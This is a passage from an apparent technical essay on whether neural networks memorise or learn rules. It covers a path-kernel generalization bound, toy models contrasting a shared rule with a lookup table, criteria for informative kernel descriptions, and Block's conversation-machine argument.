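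$$\Gamma + \varepsilon + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4n/\delta)}{2n}}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{2}{n}\sqrt{L(w_0) - L(w_T)}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n \int_0^T \|\nabla \ell(w(t), z_i)\|^2\,dt}.$$

Here $L$ is the average training loss, and $\varepsilon$ is a remainder that depends on the training time. The first square root in $\Gamma$ measures how far the training loss fell. The second grows when individual examples keep producing large gradients.

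Two small models show that $\Gamma$ can separate a shared rule from a table. Both start at zero and train on half the squared error until they fit their data.

| Model | Training data | Loss at start | $\Gamma$ | $\Gamma$ for 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared parameter, $f(x) = wx$ | Inputs 1 or −1, with the input itself as the answer | 1/2 | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 0.01 |
| A separate parameter for each possible input | $n$ different inputs, each with the answer 1 or −1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

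In the shared model, every example helps to correct the same error, so all the gradients shrink quickly. Correction takes $n$ times as long in the table, where each example corrects only its own entry. The table's actual gap is 1/2 because its loss on unseen inputs never falls. Both models have a kernel form, but their terms differ in size.

Chen and colleagues tested $\Gamma$ on a two-layer network with 400 hidden units that learned to tell cats from dogs in 4,000 photographs. Both $\Gamma$ and the actual gap rose at first and then leveled off. $\Gamma$ was much smaller than an older bound based on the size of the final weights, which came to 12,557.3 and is therefore useless for a loss between 0 and 1. Both $\Gamma$ and the gap increased with the share of labels that the researchers replaced with random ones. $\Gamma$ also tracked the gap in larger image classifiers trained with random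 batches.

These comparisons support $\Gamma$ as an indicator more than the complete bound, since they leave out the other two terms. With 4,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the last term alone is about 0.12. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is harder to judge because the theorem gives only its rate of growth. For ordinary networks, whose loss is not convex, $\varepsilon$ is guaranteed to become negligible only if the training time grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of examples. The cat-and-dog network was trained for 8,000 steps of size 0.01, or 80 units of time, while the logarithm of 4,000 is about 8.

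### When is a memory description informative?

The failures of the one-example kernel suggest four conditions for an informative memory description:

- Someone could write the kernel down before seeing the training data.
- Stating the kernel takes much less information than stating the trained model.
- The kernel is local, so that a few stored examples close to the input supply most of the output. One must also be able to measure closeness without first working out the answer.
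- The kernel and the examples together predict the model's errors, including which inputs it will get wrong and preferably what it will answer.

| Description | Fixed in advance | Cheap to state | Local | Predicts errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-example kernel of a learned function | No | No | No | No |
| Gaussian-weighted average with a small width | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tangent kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
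| Path kernel of an ordinary network | No | No | Not in general | Roughly how large the gap is, through $\Gamma$ |

The wide ReLU network's kernel is not local, but it still predicts the network's outputs far from the training data. If the network trains only on the pair (1, 2) and the correct rule is doubling, the kernel predicts that the network will correctly output 20 at input 10 but will output 0 at −10, where the correct answer is −20.

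A short training program and the data are enough to reproduce the path kernel. They also reproduce the network itself, so using the path kernel to describe the network doesn't make the description any shorter.

A description can be useful without meeting all four conditions. The Recursive Feature Machine violates the first condition because it learns its kernel for modular addition from the data. Yet the striped matrix it learns is simple to describe and explains why the machine gets unseen pairs right. A kernel that isn't local can also describe a model very well, but the model's answers then don't come from a few similar examples, so the lookup reading doesn't apply.

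### Can the same outputs settle what happens inside?

Block's argument about the conversation machine concerned how a system produces its replies. The kernel theorems equate only outputs, and even an exact equality doesn't show how a network produces them. Likewise, correct outputs alone don't show that a network has learned a rule. The Recursive Feature Machine and a neural network can both get every modular sum right, but only the Recursive Feature Machine keeps its training pairs. Barsalou made a similar point about exemplar and abstraction models of human behavior.

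We can still rule out some processes from a system's outputs if we also know its size. A network that correctly labels the parity of any row of 100 bits can't be looking up each answer in a table, because the table would need about $10^{30}$ entries. But it might compare the row with a small number of stored examples, using a kernel suited to parity.

Block's machine would also pass a test of how it would respond to other inputs, so it is more revealing to ask what would happen if someone changed the system's insides. Erasing one recorded conversation from the tape would spoil the machine's replies only in exchanges that followed that recording. Changing the doubling model's parameter from 2 to 2.1 would make every answer 5 percent too large, whereas changing one entry in a table of doubles would spoil only that answer. The pattern of errors therefore shows whether a system is multiplying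 or looking up its answers.
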